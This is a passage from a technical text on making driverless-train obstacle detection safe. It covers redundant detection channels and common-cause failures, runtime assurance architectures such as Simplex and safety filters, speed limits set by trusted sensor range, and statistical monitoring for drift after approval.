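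A designer could also feed all the sensors into one network, which might combine a faint outline in the image with a few lidar points that are inconclusive on their own. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020), however, argues that overlapping fields of view provide redundancy but not independence, and recommends separate channels, each able to keep a road vehicle running safely without the other.

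### Voting rules

Separate channels will sometimes disagree, so the designer needs a rule for when to brake. Suppose each of three channels misses 1% of people and wrongly reports an obstacle on one in every 1,000 kilometres of clear track. If their errors are independent, the possible rules compare as follows.

| The train brakes if an obstacle is reported by | People missed | One false stop every |
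|---|---|---|
| Any channel | 0.0001% | 330 km |
| At least two channels | 0.03% | 330,000 km |
| All three channels | 3% | 1 billion km |

Two-out-of-three voting can reject a correct detection, even though it seems like a sensible compromise. If two channels are cameras and the third is a lidar, both cameras can miss a person on a dark night and outvote the lidar that detected them.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested similar rules on simulated street scenes, using a score that penalises both missed objects and false detections. A single model scored 0.522. Four models together scored 0.609 when at least half of them had to agree on a detection, but adding a weak fifth model lowered the score to 0.559.

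### The common-cause sum

If two channels each miss 1% of obstacles independently, they both miss 0.01%. A common-cause failure is one event that makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. If a share $\beta$ of each channel's misses $p$ has a common cause and the rest are independent, the chance that both miss is

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $p$ at 1% and $\beta$ at a tenth, this gives 0.1% + 0.008%, or about 0.11%. That is 11 times the figure for independent channels, and nearly all of it comes from the common failures. A third channel with the same common failures would reduce the total only to 0.10%.

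A common cause can make two channels miss the same person even when neither has a fault. Suppose two channels detect everyone except in low sun, which affects 2% of encounters, and that in low sun each misses half of the people, independently of the other. Each channel then misses 1% of people overall. Both miss a quarter of the people in low sun, or 0.5% of all people, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent overall. The errors are independent within each lighting condition but not across all encounters, because low sun makes detection harder for both channels.

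### Six channels for a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues carried out a full risk assessment of a design with several detection channels for driverless freight trains on open lines at up to 120 km/h. They aim for at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, the upper limit of the SIL 3 range, on the grounds that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

Their detector has three modules with two channels each. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and each has its own cameras, processor and power supply. A module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. A further voter brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track. They call this "three out of three", counting the modules that must report a clear track for the train to continue. Engineers who count the modules needed to trigger the brakes would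 call it "one out of three".

The assessment has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree for one module. At the top is the hazard, "no obstacle" reported when one is present. Below it are the ways this can happen, such as a voter mishandling contradictory answers, or both channels failing at once because of their sensors or their image evaluation.
2. Estimate by statistical tests how often each channel misses an obstacle.
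3. Test whether the two channels err independently.
4. Model the module as a Markov chain, a set of states with a rate for each move between them. Both channels sense, evaluate and communicate, and then the voter decides. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in the hazard. It leaves the two miss rates as symbols, so that engineers can insert measured values later.
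5. Combine three modules and compare the result with the limit.

The model checking showed that sensor and voter faults hardly matter. A module's chance of missing an obstacle is essentially the product of its channels' miss rates. Gleirscher and colleagues assume 4% for each, since published results suggested that neither technique could yet get below 2%. The product is 0.0016. At their rate of one obstacle or degraded image every 12 hours, one module has 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own inputs, but the slip doesn't affect the final result.) For three independent modules,

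$$\frac{1}{12\ \text{h}} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

This is about 300 times better than the limit. Apart from the 12-hour term, the result is 4% raised to the sixth power, so it depends almost entirely on the assumption that misses are independent. The next table keeps the same miss rates and relaxes that assumption.

| Assumption about the six channels | Dangerous misses per hour | Within 10⁻⁷? |
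|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |
| One obstacle in a million defeats all six | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ | Just |
| 1% of each module's misses are common to all modules | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | No |
| 10% are common to all modules | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | No |
| The three networks always err together, and so do the three conventional programs | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | No |

In the last row, three modules are no better than one. The independence test in step 3 compares the network with the conventional program inside a module, but it does not compare the three networks with one another. Instead, the paper requires the modules to use different training and software.

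The design would probably also stop the train often, because any of the six channels can halt it. If each channel raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, at different times, the train stops about every 17 hours. The Markov model's inputs include only obstacles and degraded images, not clear track, so it gives no estimate of needless stops.

### Is such a train "already certifiable today"?

Gleirscher and colleagues say that it is, even with cameras as the only sensors. Their reasons for believing that the channels are independent are too weak to support this claim.

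They accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can blind every camera at once, but expect at least one channel to detect this and stop the train, because consecutive images will show no shapes or only noise. That may work in dense fog. But based on the earlier braking figures, a train at 120 km/h needs about 760 metres to stop. In fog with 500 metres of visibility, the images still show nearby rails and signals clearly, but none of the six channels can see a person 700 metres away.

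To test the image evaluation, the paper proposes finding the pixels on which each channel based its answer and checking statistically whether the two sets are independent. If they are, the paper concludes that the channels' misses are independent too. This doesn't follow, because one channel might rely on heads and the other on legs, and both could still miss a person under a blanket. Dependence between the pixels may also be a sign of quality, since two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle.

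The claim is also legally narrower than it sounds. According to the paper's conclusion, EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, not imperfect learning, so the European railway standards alone can't support certification. The paper proposes the American standard ANSI/UL 4600, which contains no SIL-style numerical limits. An authority would have to accept that standard, and somebody would have to build the detector and replace the assumed 4% with measurements. It would be fairer to say that the detector is certifiable if the channels prove to be independent.

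### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers have tested the same assumption of independence in N-version programming, where separate teams each write a program from one specification and a voter compares the outputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, chiefly in geometric calculations.

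Supporters of N-version programming objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers described it as a test of one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. The experiment does not settle whether several versions are still better than one.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. If failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once per million inputs, so voting would have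 reduced failures by a factor of over 800 instead of about three.

Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Learned detectors probably have the same problem, since their training data and labels largely serve as their specification.

### How often neural networks err on the same images

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured the correlation $\rho$ between the errors of two small image classifiers. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the networks always fail on the same images. For two channels with the same low miss rate $p$,

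$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

On handwritten letters, the correlation between the networks' errors was 0.71 when they were trained on the same images and 0.58 when they were trained on separate ones. On small photographs, it fell from about 0.74 to 0.65. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made hardly any difference. If a correlation of 0.58 carried over to two detectors that each miss 1% of people, both would miss the same 0.6% or so, and adding the second channel would cut misses by less than half.

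The researchers then trained networks specifically to make different mistakes. This lowered the correlation, but taking it too far also made the networks perform worse. Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When five networks each received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25.

Nagao and Machida tested full object detectors in a driving simulator. One model got 19.4% of objects wrong, counting both misses and false detections. Five different models were all wrong on 4.4% of objects. If their errors had been independent, and each model had been as accurate as the first, that figure would have been about 0.03%. Pairs from the same YOLO family shared errors on roughly 15% of objects, while the pair with the least overlap shared errors on only 7%.

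In this experiment, using a different model reduced common errors more than using a different view. Two models on one camera left about as many common errors as one model on five cameras. This seems to contradict Gottschalk and colleagues, but their architectures differed by only one extra layer, while the cameras here were only 30 centimetres apart. Both results suggest that channels must differ substantially to make different errors.

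None of these tests involved trains, and the networks erred far more often than an obstacle detector would be allowed to. The correlations between their errors might not hold at a miss rate of 1%. Assuming lower correlations at that rate would be optimistic, because the errors that remain as detectors improve may be on the hard cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models agree more often in their errors, though that may not apply to vision.

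### Fog, low sun and shared labels

Where low sun is a concern, a lidar is a much better addition to a camera than a second camera beside it, because a lidar emits its own light. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, so a designer who wants a channel that still works in fog will probably add radar. Even these three sensors can share a cause of error. Possenti and colleagues cite work on heat disturbing the calibration of both lidar and radar, so hot weather could affect both channels at once, although they work on quite different physical principles.

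Shared labels are harder to notice. Suppose the annotators draw boxes around people in camera images and software copies the boxes to the lidar data. If the annotators skip people lying down, the camera and lidar networks both learn to ignore them. If the same team labels the test data, the tests won't count those people as missed.

Different techniques can also fail on the same person for different reasons. A network may miss someone lying between the rails because its training data included few such examples. A conventional program that brakes only for objects that reach at least 30 centimetres above the rail will miss the same person because they are too low. Using separate suppliers, sensors and training data would not prevent this.

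### What an assessor could accept as evidence

Records of separate suppliers, data and power supplies are worth having, but they don't give a number. Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately.

Measuring the dependence between channels requires running them all on the same encounters and counting the joint misses. This saves little testing compared with measuring the joint miss rate directly. To support a joint miss rate below 0.01%, a direct test needs about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing that the correlation between two channels with 1% miss rates is low enough takes about 27,000 encounters, even if the measured correlation is exactly zero. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA make a similar argument about separately written programs. They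 argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace an experiment.

For safe.trAIn's target of 1%, the developer doesn't need to assume that the channels are independent. The developer can test the combined system as a single detector, and 299 representative encounters without a miss are enough. The system may well pass only because it has several channels.

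For stricter targets, an assessor could reasonably refuse to multiply miss rates and require an allowance for common causes. Tests in the worst conditions would show whether that allowance is too small. In the low-sun example, 100 staged encounters at sunset would produce about 25 joint misses, while 100 in ordinary light would produce none. The fault injection toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released, which has 94 ways to degrade camera, lidar and radar data, could help prepare such tests. Their examples show the degraded data but do not measure how many obstacles a detector then misses.

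Disagreements recorded in service are also useful, because each one reveals an error in at least one channel. But they are poor evidence about joint misses. In 10,000 encounters of the low-sun example, the first channel would miss 50 people whom the second found, the second would miss another 50 whom the first found, and both would find 9,850. An engineer who assumed independence would estimate the number missed by both at 50 × 50 / 9,850, or about 0.25, when the true number would be 50.

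## Runtime assurance: a simpler part that can take over

Extra detection channels can reduce the number of people a train fails to detect, but the detector and driving software still control the train. Runtime assurance limits that control. A simpler part, which engineers can verify, monitors the complex one and takes over before the system crosses a safety limit.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times, and at about the third call the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needs no model of the pilot. It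 predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre if that path comes too close to the terrain on a stored map.

Railways have long used a similar idea in train protection.

Redundant channels all do the same job, and a rule combines their outputs. In runtime assurance, the backup can do the job very badly as long as the result is safe. For example, a controller that can only stop the train can't keep to a timetable, but it may be a good backup.

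An OOD monitor only flags inputs that look unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues describe detection as a step that may then allow a mitigating action, but the right action depends on what the train is doing. A train standing at a platform need not react to an unfamiliar image, but one approaching a buffer stop too fast must brake even if the view is familiar. An OOD alarm can be one of the triggers in a runtime assurance system.

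### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without letting it add, change or delete anything, and then check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting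 it.

A command to a moving machine is harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha proposes checking only where the command leads. The monitor rejects any command that might take the machine to a state from which the simple controller can't recover, and the machine carries out the rest. His example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated, its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft should always fly within the limits that the secondary controller can handle. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

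On a train, one cycle might go like this:

1. The complex controller, which may include learned components, proposes a command such as "hold 72 km/h".
2. The monitor calculates where the train would be, and how fast it would be going, a moment after obeying.
3. It checks whether the verified controller could still stop the train in time from there.
4. If so, the command goes to the motors and brakes. If not, a switch gives control to the verified controller, which brakes.
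5. After a takeover, a release rule determines when the complex controller gets control back.

This works even if nobody has verified the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes the purpose as restricting what a learned controller may do, while accepting that complete verification is often not possible. But Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the verified part, and that the verified part always runs on time. If both share a processor and a neural network uses all the computing time, a correct brake command may come too late.

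The release rule, which decides when the learned controller gets control back, is easy to neglect. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that in the traditional design the verified controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. They add a way to return control to the neural controller and a way to retrain it after it has proposed something unsafe. A railway could return control without retraining, since retraining on a train in service would change a component that an assessor had approved. If the rule returns control too readily, the train might brake, release and brake again every few seconds. AutomatedTrain's rule of leaving the restart to a person would prevent this.

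### Switching while recovery is still possible

Step 3 is the difficult one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. If the monitor switches too early, it interrupts a train that was in no danger, and if it switches too late, the verified controller can't help.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state in which the accident has not happened, from the safe set, which contains only those from which the system can keep avoiding it. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

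For a train, let $d$ be the length of track ahead that is known to be clear, $v$ the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes bite and $a$ the braking rate. The constraint is simply $d \ge 0$. The safe set $S$ contains the states in which

$$h = d - vt - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0$$

so $h$ is the distance left over after an immediate stop. The controller must also make this set *forward invariant*, which means that a system that is inside it stays inside. If $x(s)$ is the state at time $s$, the condition is

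$$x(s_0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(s) \in S \quad \text{for all } s \ge s_0$$

Forward invariance depends on a train's brakes as well as its position and speed. A train travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 0.8 m/s² after a 2-second delay needs 290 metres to stop. With 300 metres of clear track, it is inside the safe set with 10 metres to spare. If wet leaves cut braking to 0.6 m/s², it needs 373 metres and is outside the safe set at the same position and speed.

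The monitor also has to look one step ahead. If it checks once a second and no more track is known to be clear by the next check, the same train will then have 280 metres left and need 290 to stop. The train therefore has to brake now, while $h$ is still positive.

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, as with this formula, or have the monitor repeatedly simulate the stop from the current state. Simulation handles gradients and changing conditions better, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that its predictions may become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

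### Safety filters

A Simplex switch either does nothing or takes over completely, so passengers may feel a jolt when it intervenes. A safety filter changes the command gradually. It selects the safe command closest to the one the complex controller issued.

The usual tool is a control barrier function, which is a function like $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts only commands for which

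$$\frac{dh}{ds} \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. (Hobbs and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero in place of $\gamma h$.) At the edge, $h$ is zero, so the condition forbids it to fall any further. Further inside, $h$ may fall, but only slowly when little of it is left.

For the train, this limits the acceleration $u$ to

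$$u \le \frac{\gamma h - v}{t + v/a}$$

The table compares a switch and a filter in separate situations, all at 72 km/h and with $\gamma$ at 0.1 per second. It accounts for the brake delay only by reserving extra distance, but a real design would have to model how the brakes respond.

| Clear track ahead | Distance to spare ($h$) | Simplex switch | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 m | 200 m | Does nothing | Allows the train to hold its speed but not to accelerate |
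| 390 m | 100 m | Does nothing | Brakes at 0.37 m/s² or more |
| 290 m | 0 m | Brakes at the full 0.8 m/s² | Brakes at 0.74 m/s² or more |

Engineers have to show that the filter can always find a permissible command. Here it can, because the braking it requires is always below the 0.8 m/s² available.

The filter gives a smoother ride but requires a lower top speed. With a detector that has a constant range of 300 metres, a train could travel at up to 73 km/h with the switch but only about 52 km/h with this filter. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 per second raises the filter's limit to 71 km/h but removes most of the smoothness. In Hobbs and colleagues' simulation of a vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle, the filters were also slightly more cautious than the switches. For trains, a simple compromise might be a switch that applies the service brake first and keeps the emergency brake in reserve.

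### ASTM F3269

Aviation has a published standard for runtime assurance, F3269. NASA traces it to its own work on small drones, which combined ground avoidance, a geofence (a boundary the drone may not cross) and a forced-landing system. The standards organisation ASTM published the first edition in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021).

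The standard divides the system into five parts. The last column adapts them to an imaginary train.

| Part | What it does | On a train |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Does the normal job, without evidence that meets aviation standards | Learned detector and software that chooses the speed |
| Input Manager | Validates incoming data and compares them for consistency | Compares wheel rotation with satellite positioning |
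| Safety Monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and decides which part should be in control | Compares speed with stopping distance |
| Switch | Passes on the output of one part only | Connects the chosen part to the brakes |
| Recovery Function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Slows or stops the train |

All of these except the Complex Function must be "assured", meaning that there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously. A safety assessment determines how much evidence is enough.

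The standard also defines coverage as the conditions in which the monitor and the recovery function both work. Suppose a train's monitor works on every gradient, but its engineers have verified the recovery braking only on gradients up to 2.5%. A 4% descent is outside the coverage, and the monitor's alarm would be of little use there. If the system crosses one of its predefined limits, ASTM counts that as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system, whatever the Complex Function did. This rule is sensible because it stops a developer from blaming the neural network for an accident that the monitor was there to prevent.

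According to ASTM, the architecture also lets developers upgrade the Complex Function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. Hobbs and colleagues argue that developers can replace the primary controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. For an obstacle detector, this holds only if the monitor doesn't depend on the detector's output.

F3269 covers architecture and good practice, mainly for drones, and an aircraft that follows it still needs approval. It does not settle how much runtime assurance can compensate for a poor Complex Function. Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. The 2017 edition of the standard suggests that repeated takeovers during one mission may mean the Complex Function is working badly. Counting takeovers would be useful on a railway too.

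### Evidence from aircraft and robots

The Arizona rescue is strong evidence that runtime assurance can work, although the unverified controller was a human pilot. Auto GCAS's developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to set when the system takes over. It now waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would be too late.

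Part of this design would be wrong for a driverless train. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, since a pilot is normally there to fly the aircraft. A driverless train should slow down after the same failure. Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more when they knew it was 98% reliable. If that means it fails in 2 emergencies out of 100, it is good enough for a system that acts only after a pilot has failed, but it would miss safe.trAIn's 1% target for a train's only lookout.

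*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which software checks the backup controller's output while the system runs, so the backup does not have to be verified in advance. The paper presents two case studies with learned controllers. In one, neural networks control groups of F-16s and occasionally give unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions.

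Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets anyone send in a program to control its small robots. The operators therefore can't verify the programs beforehand. They treat each one as a black box and use a safety filter based on control barrier functions to prevent the robots from colliding.

In the Robotarium, a motion-capture system measures the robots' positions. Auto GCAS has a terrain map and a navigation system, neither of which depends on the pilot keeping watch. A proof that aircraft will not collide likewise assumes that their positions are known. An obstacle detector's main task is to find out where people are, so a railway can't assume that correct information about their positions already exists.

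### Capping speed by trusted range

Even so, a verified part can do something valuable for a train that relies on a learned detector. If the detector can be trusted up to a range $R$, the train must be able to stop within $R$. Solving the braking formula for speed gives

$$v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2aR}$$

With a 2-second delay and a 300-metre range, this gives 73 km/h, as in the earlier braking example. The table also covers other ranges and a wet rail.

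| Trusted range | Highest speed at 0.8 m/s² | Highest speed at 0.6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 40 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 200 m | 59 km/h | 52 km/h |
| 300 m | 73 km/h | 64 km/h |
| 500 m | 96 km/h | 84 km/h |
| 1,000 m | 138 km/h | 120 km/h |

A few lines of conventional code can enforce such a limit, and engineers can trace and test them in the usual way. The train won't exceed the limit, whatever speed the learned components command.

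The trusted range can also change while the train is moving. Suppose the train is travelling at 73 km/h when it enters fog that cuts the range from 300 to 150 metres, which lowers the speed limit to 50 km/h. The detector has already checked the next 300 metres, so the train stays within the checked track if it brakes at once and nobody steps out. It reaches 50 km/h after about 180 metres and ten seconds. But if the monitor takes three seconds to detect the fog, the train covers another 61 metres first, and a full stop would end 61 metres beyond the checked track. The speed limit must therefore allow for the monitor's delay. With three extra seconds, the limit for a range of 300 metres falls from 73 to 66 km/h.

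The speed cap rules out accidents in which the train detects a person but is going too fast to stop. It doesn't prevent accidents in which the detector misses a person within its trusted range.

### A correct check on a wrong picture

A monitor can check a command against a known state, but it usually gets its information about the track from the same sensors as the part it supervises. This is the main weakness of runtime assurance for obstacle detection. If the detector misses someone sitting on the track 250 metres ahead, the monitor may receive a clear distance of $d = 300$ metres, correctly calculate that the train can stop within that distance, and let it continue.

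Sha's sorting program avoids this problem because checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. A checker can confirm a detector's report of an obstacle by examining one place, but to confirm a report of clear track it has to search the whole track, which is the detector's original task.

Under ASTM's rules, the assured parts may not directly use and trust data from an unassured source. A "track clear" message from a learned detector is unassured, so the Input Manager has to validate it first. The standard suggests comparing independently measured quantities with known models of how they behave. That works well for speed and position, which obey the laws of motion, but a person can appear on the track without contradicting any of the train's other measurements.

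The monitor can still use the learned detector, but only to slow or stop the train. If the detector reports a person, the train can brake without verifying the report, because a mistake leads only to a needless stop. A report that the track is clear should never by itself raise the permitted speed. With this rule, the learned component can add to the protection the verified parts provide, though it will cause some false alarms.

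### Independent sensors, maps and trackside detection

The monitor could have its own sensor. Thomas and Conrad use the term "doer-checker pair" for a learned component and a conventional one that checks it. A lidar with a fixed height rule could be the checker, though it is known to be weak in fog and at detecting people lying flat.

A checker with a shorter range than the doer can also take over too late. Suppose the camera and its network work up to 300 metres but the verified lidar reaches only 150. If the train is travelling at 73 km/h and the network misses someone, the lidar detects them at 150 metres and the train hits them at about 56 km/h. The condition for Simplex doesn't hold, because recovery is no longer possible when the verified part takes over. To meet the condition, the train has to run at 50 km/h, so a 30-kilometre journey without stops takes about 36 minutes instead of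 25.

At 50 km/h, however, the learned detector's purpose is unclear. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple design can meet the requirements, because the extra parts cost money and can themselves fail. AutomatedTrain's engineers made a similar choice at 40 km/h. A short-range checker is still worthwhile on a faster train because it reduces the speed of some impacts, but the developer can't claim that it guarantees a stop.

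Maps are cheaper, and they help more with setting the trusted range than with detecting people. On a curve with a radius of 500 metres and a wall 5 metres from the centre of the track, even the best camera can see only about 140 metres ahead. A surveyed map lets the verified part lower the speed cap to 49 km/h before the train reaches the curve. The map can also help test visibility, for example by identifying a signal mast that the sensors should detect at 300 metres. A failed test is a good reason to slow down, but a successful one is weaker evidence because a steel mast may be much easier to detect than a person in a dark coat. Somebody also has to update the map when a mast moves or a hedge grows.

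Trackside sensors solve the problem of range because they can watch a place while the train is still kilometres away. They suit level crossings and stations, where people are likely to be. Covering a whole line is much harder. If each sensor watches 400 metres, a 100-kilometre line needs 250. If each fails once in 50,000 hours, the line has a failure about every 200 hours, and trains have to slow down at that spot until someone repairs the sensor. With sensors at only 20 level crossings, there is a failure every 2,500 hours.

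Early warning can also be out of date. A train travelling at 160 km/h has to receive the "clear" message 1.3 kilometres before the crossing, and someone can easily walk onto the track in the roughly 30 seconds before it arrives. Barriers reduce the risk, and the train's own detector may still help, but braking can no longer prevent every collision.

### When stopping is not safe

A runtime assurance system needs a safe state to end in. Hobbs and colleagues call a collection of such states a backup set. A ground vehicle can usually stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft may need to fly in a safe circle instead. Trains can stop too, but some places are unsafe to stop in. The clearest case is the earlier example of a burning train that halts in a tunnel. A viaduct without a walkway is also a bad place to stop if the passengers have to get out.

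Engineers can include where the train stops in the definition of the safe state. Suppose a train approaches a tunnel at 80 km/h and needs 350 metres to stop. If an alarm comes 200 metres before the entrance, the front of the train ends up 150 metres inside. To be able to stop the train outside, the monitor has to decide at least 350 metres before the entrance. It should let the train continue only if the train could still get through the tunnel after any single failure that the safety case considers.

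The best response also depends on the alarm. If a lens is dirty and the detector's trusted range has fallen to 60 metres, the train can continue at 30 km/h and leave a 2-kilometre tunnel in about four minutes, which may well be safer than waiting inside for help. If the detector reports a person 300 metres ahead, the train has to brake, even in a tunnel. If there is also a fire on board, no response is clearly safe, and someone has to decide in advance which hazard takes priority.

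Aircraft designers have the same difficulty. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems with several recovery functions, in which a manoeuvre to avoid the ground may take an aircraft across a geofence. One solution is to deal with the most urgent danger first. Another is to combine the recovery functions to find a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but this costs more and takes longer to develop.

People walking on the line make both stopping and restarting more dangerous. If a train waits long enough, passengers may open the doors and climb down, possibly onto the neighbouring track. The fleet with a sensitive detector in the earlier example made 5,000 needless stops a year and met people on the track 500 times. If passengers climbed out after only one in 100 of the needless stops, there would be 50 more occasions with people on the line, often in groups. The control centre would have to stop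 or slow other trains before letting anyone out, and account for everyone before the train moved again.

### Plans that a computer makes on the way

A fallback planner chooses the recovery while the system is running. This suits robots and aircraft, which can often avoid an obstacle in several ways. The planner doesn't have to be reliable if a separate checker examines each plan. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system can store the last plan that passed and use it if the planner later fails to find a new one. The planner can then be a neural network, and its failure to produce a good plan reduces performance but doesn't remove the safety guarantee.

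A train needs a much simpler version. It can't steer, so its plan is mostly a speed for each stretch of track and a place to stop. The planner might propose "slow to 30 km/h, leave the tunnel and stop at the next station". The checker would confirm that the train has permission to run that far, that it can stop within its trusted range throughout, and that the station is on the list of approved stopping places. For most lines, engineers could prepare all the sensible plans in a table.

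A stored plan can be relied on only while the information behind it remains true. The stop that passed the check five seconds ago depended on the track being clear, and somebody may have stepped onto it since. The checker can easily reconfirm the position of the tunnel and the strength of the brakes, but it needs a new observation from a trustworthy sensor to confirm that nobody is on the track.

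## Changes after approval: drift, retraining and new versions

An approval goes out of date, usually over months or years. The assessor approved one version of the detector, based on tests with certain cameras on a line that looked a certain way. The detector, the cameras and the line's appearance can all change while the train stays in service.

### What changes on the line and on the train

Drift is a lasting change, after training, in the operating data or in what they mean. For example, a hedge that grows a little closer to the track each year causes drift. Seasonal changes in the leaves and the height of the sun don't count if the training recordings cover a full year, because the same conditions return.

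Cameras also drift as their lenses collect scratches and haze. At some point in a train's thirty-year life, the manufacturer will stop making that camera model, and even a better replacement may produce colours and edges unlike those in the training images.

A railway may also want to fit the approved detector to new rolling stock. If the camera from the braking example, with its 30-degree field of view, is mounted 3.2 metres above the rail instead of 2.4, the track 100 metres ahead appears about 30 pixels lower in the image, nearly half the height of a person at that distance. The surroundings of the track also change as builders put up noise barriers and people start using new kinds of scooter.

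Retraining changes the model. The model's output can also change without retraining, because a new processor or software library may round numbers differently and so reverse a borderline detection.

### Comparing the fleet's data with earlier data

An OOD monitor judges one image at a time. To detect drift, engineers compare whole collections of images, for example last November's with this November's. A two-sample test shows whether the difference between two collections is larger than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, takes one measurement per image, such as brightness. For every value $x$, it compares the share of images at or below $x$ in each collection, and finds the largest gap:

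$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{then}}(x) - F_{\text{now}}(x)\right|$$

With $n$ and $m$ independent images, and no real change, $D$ exceeds $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$ about one time in 20. This limit is 6 percentage points for two collections of 1,000 images and 0.6 points for two collections of 100,000, a number that a fleet easily records. With that many images, almost any difference exceeds the limit, including one caused by a slightly sunnier month, so engineers also need to decide in advance how large a gap would matter.

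Taking one image of each place per journey is better because successive frames aren't independent. Comparing the same places in the same calendar month also keeps seasonal differences from affecting the result, but this isn't possible in the first year of service unless the developer recorded the line for a year beforehand.

### A control limit crossed

A control chart tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its usual range. It is most useful when the correct answer is known, as it is for surveyed signal masts. Imagine that each train passes 400 masts a week and normally finds 2% of them late, meaning less than 300 metres ahead. The expected count is 8 a week, with a standard deviation of

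$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 2.8$$

The customary upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 16.4, so 17 or more late detections raise an alarm. The table follows one train. Its last column keeps a running total of how far each count exceeds 9.4, which is the average plus half a standard deviation. Counts below 9.4 reduce the total, but never below zero. A total above 11.2, or four standard deviations, raises an alarm. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum chart.

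| Week | Masts found late | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 13 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 15 | 11.8 (alarm) |
| 7 | 14 | 16.4 |
| 8 | 18 (alarm) | 25.0 |

The weekly count crosses its limit in week 8. The cumulative sum crosses its own limit two weeks earlier, because it adds up a run of moderately bad weeks.

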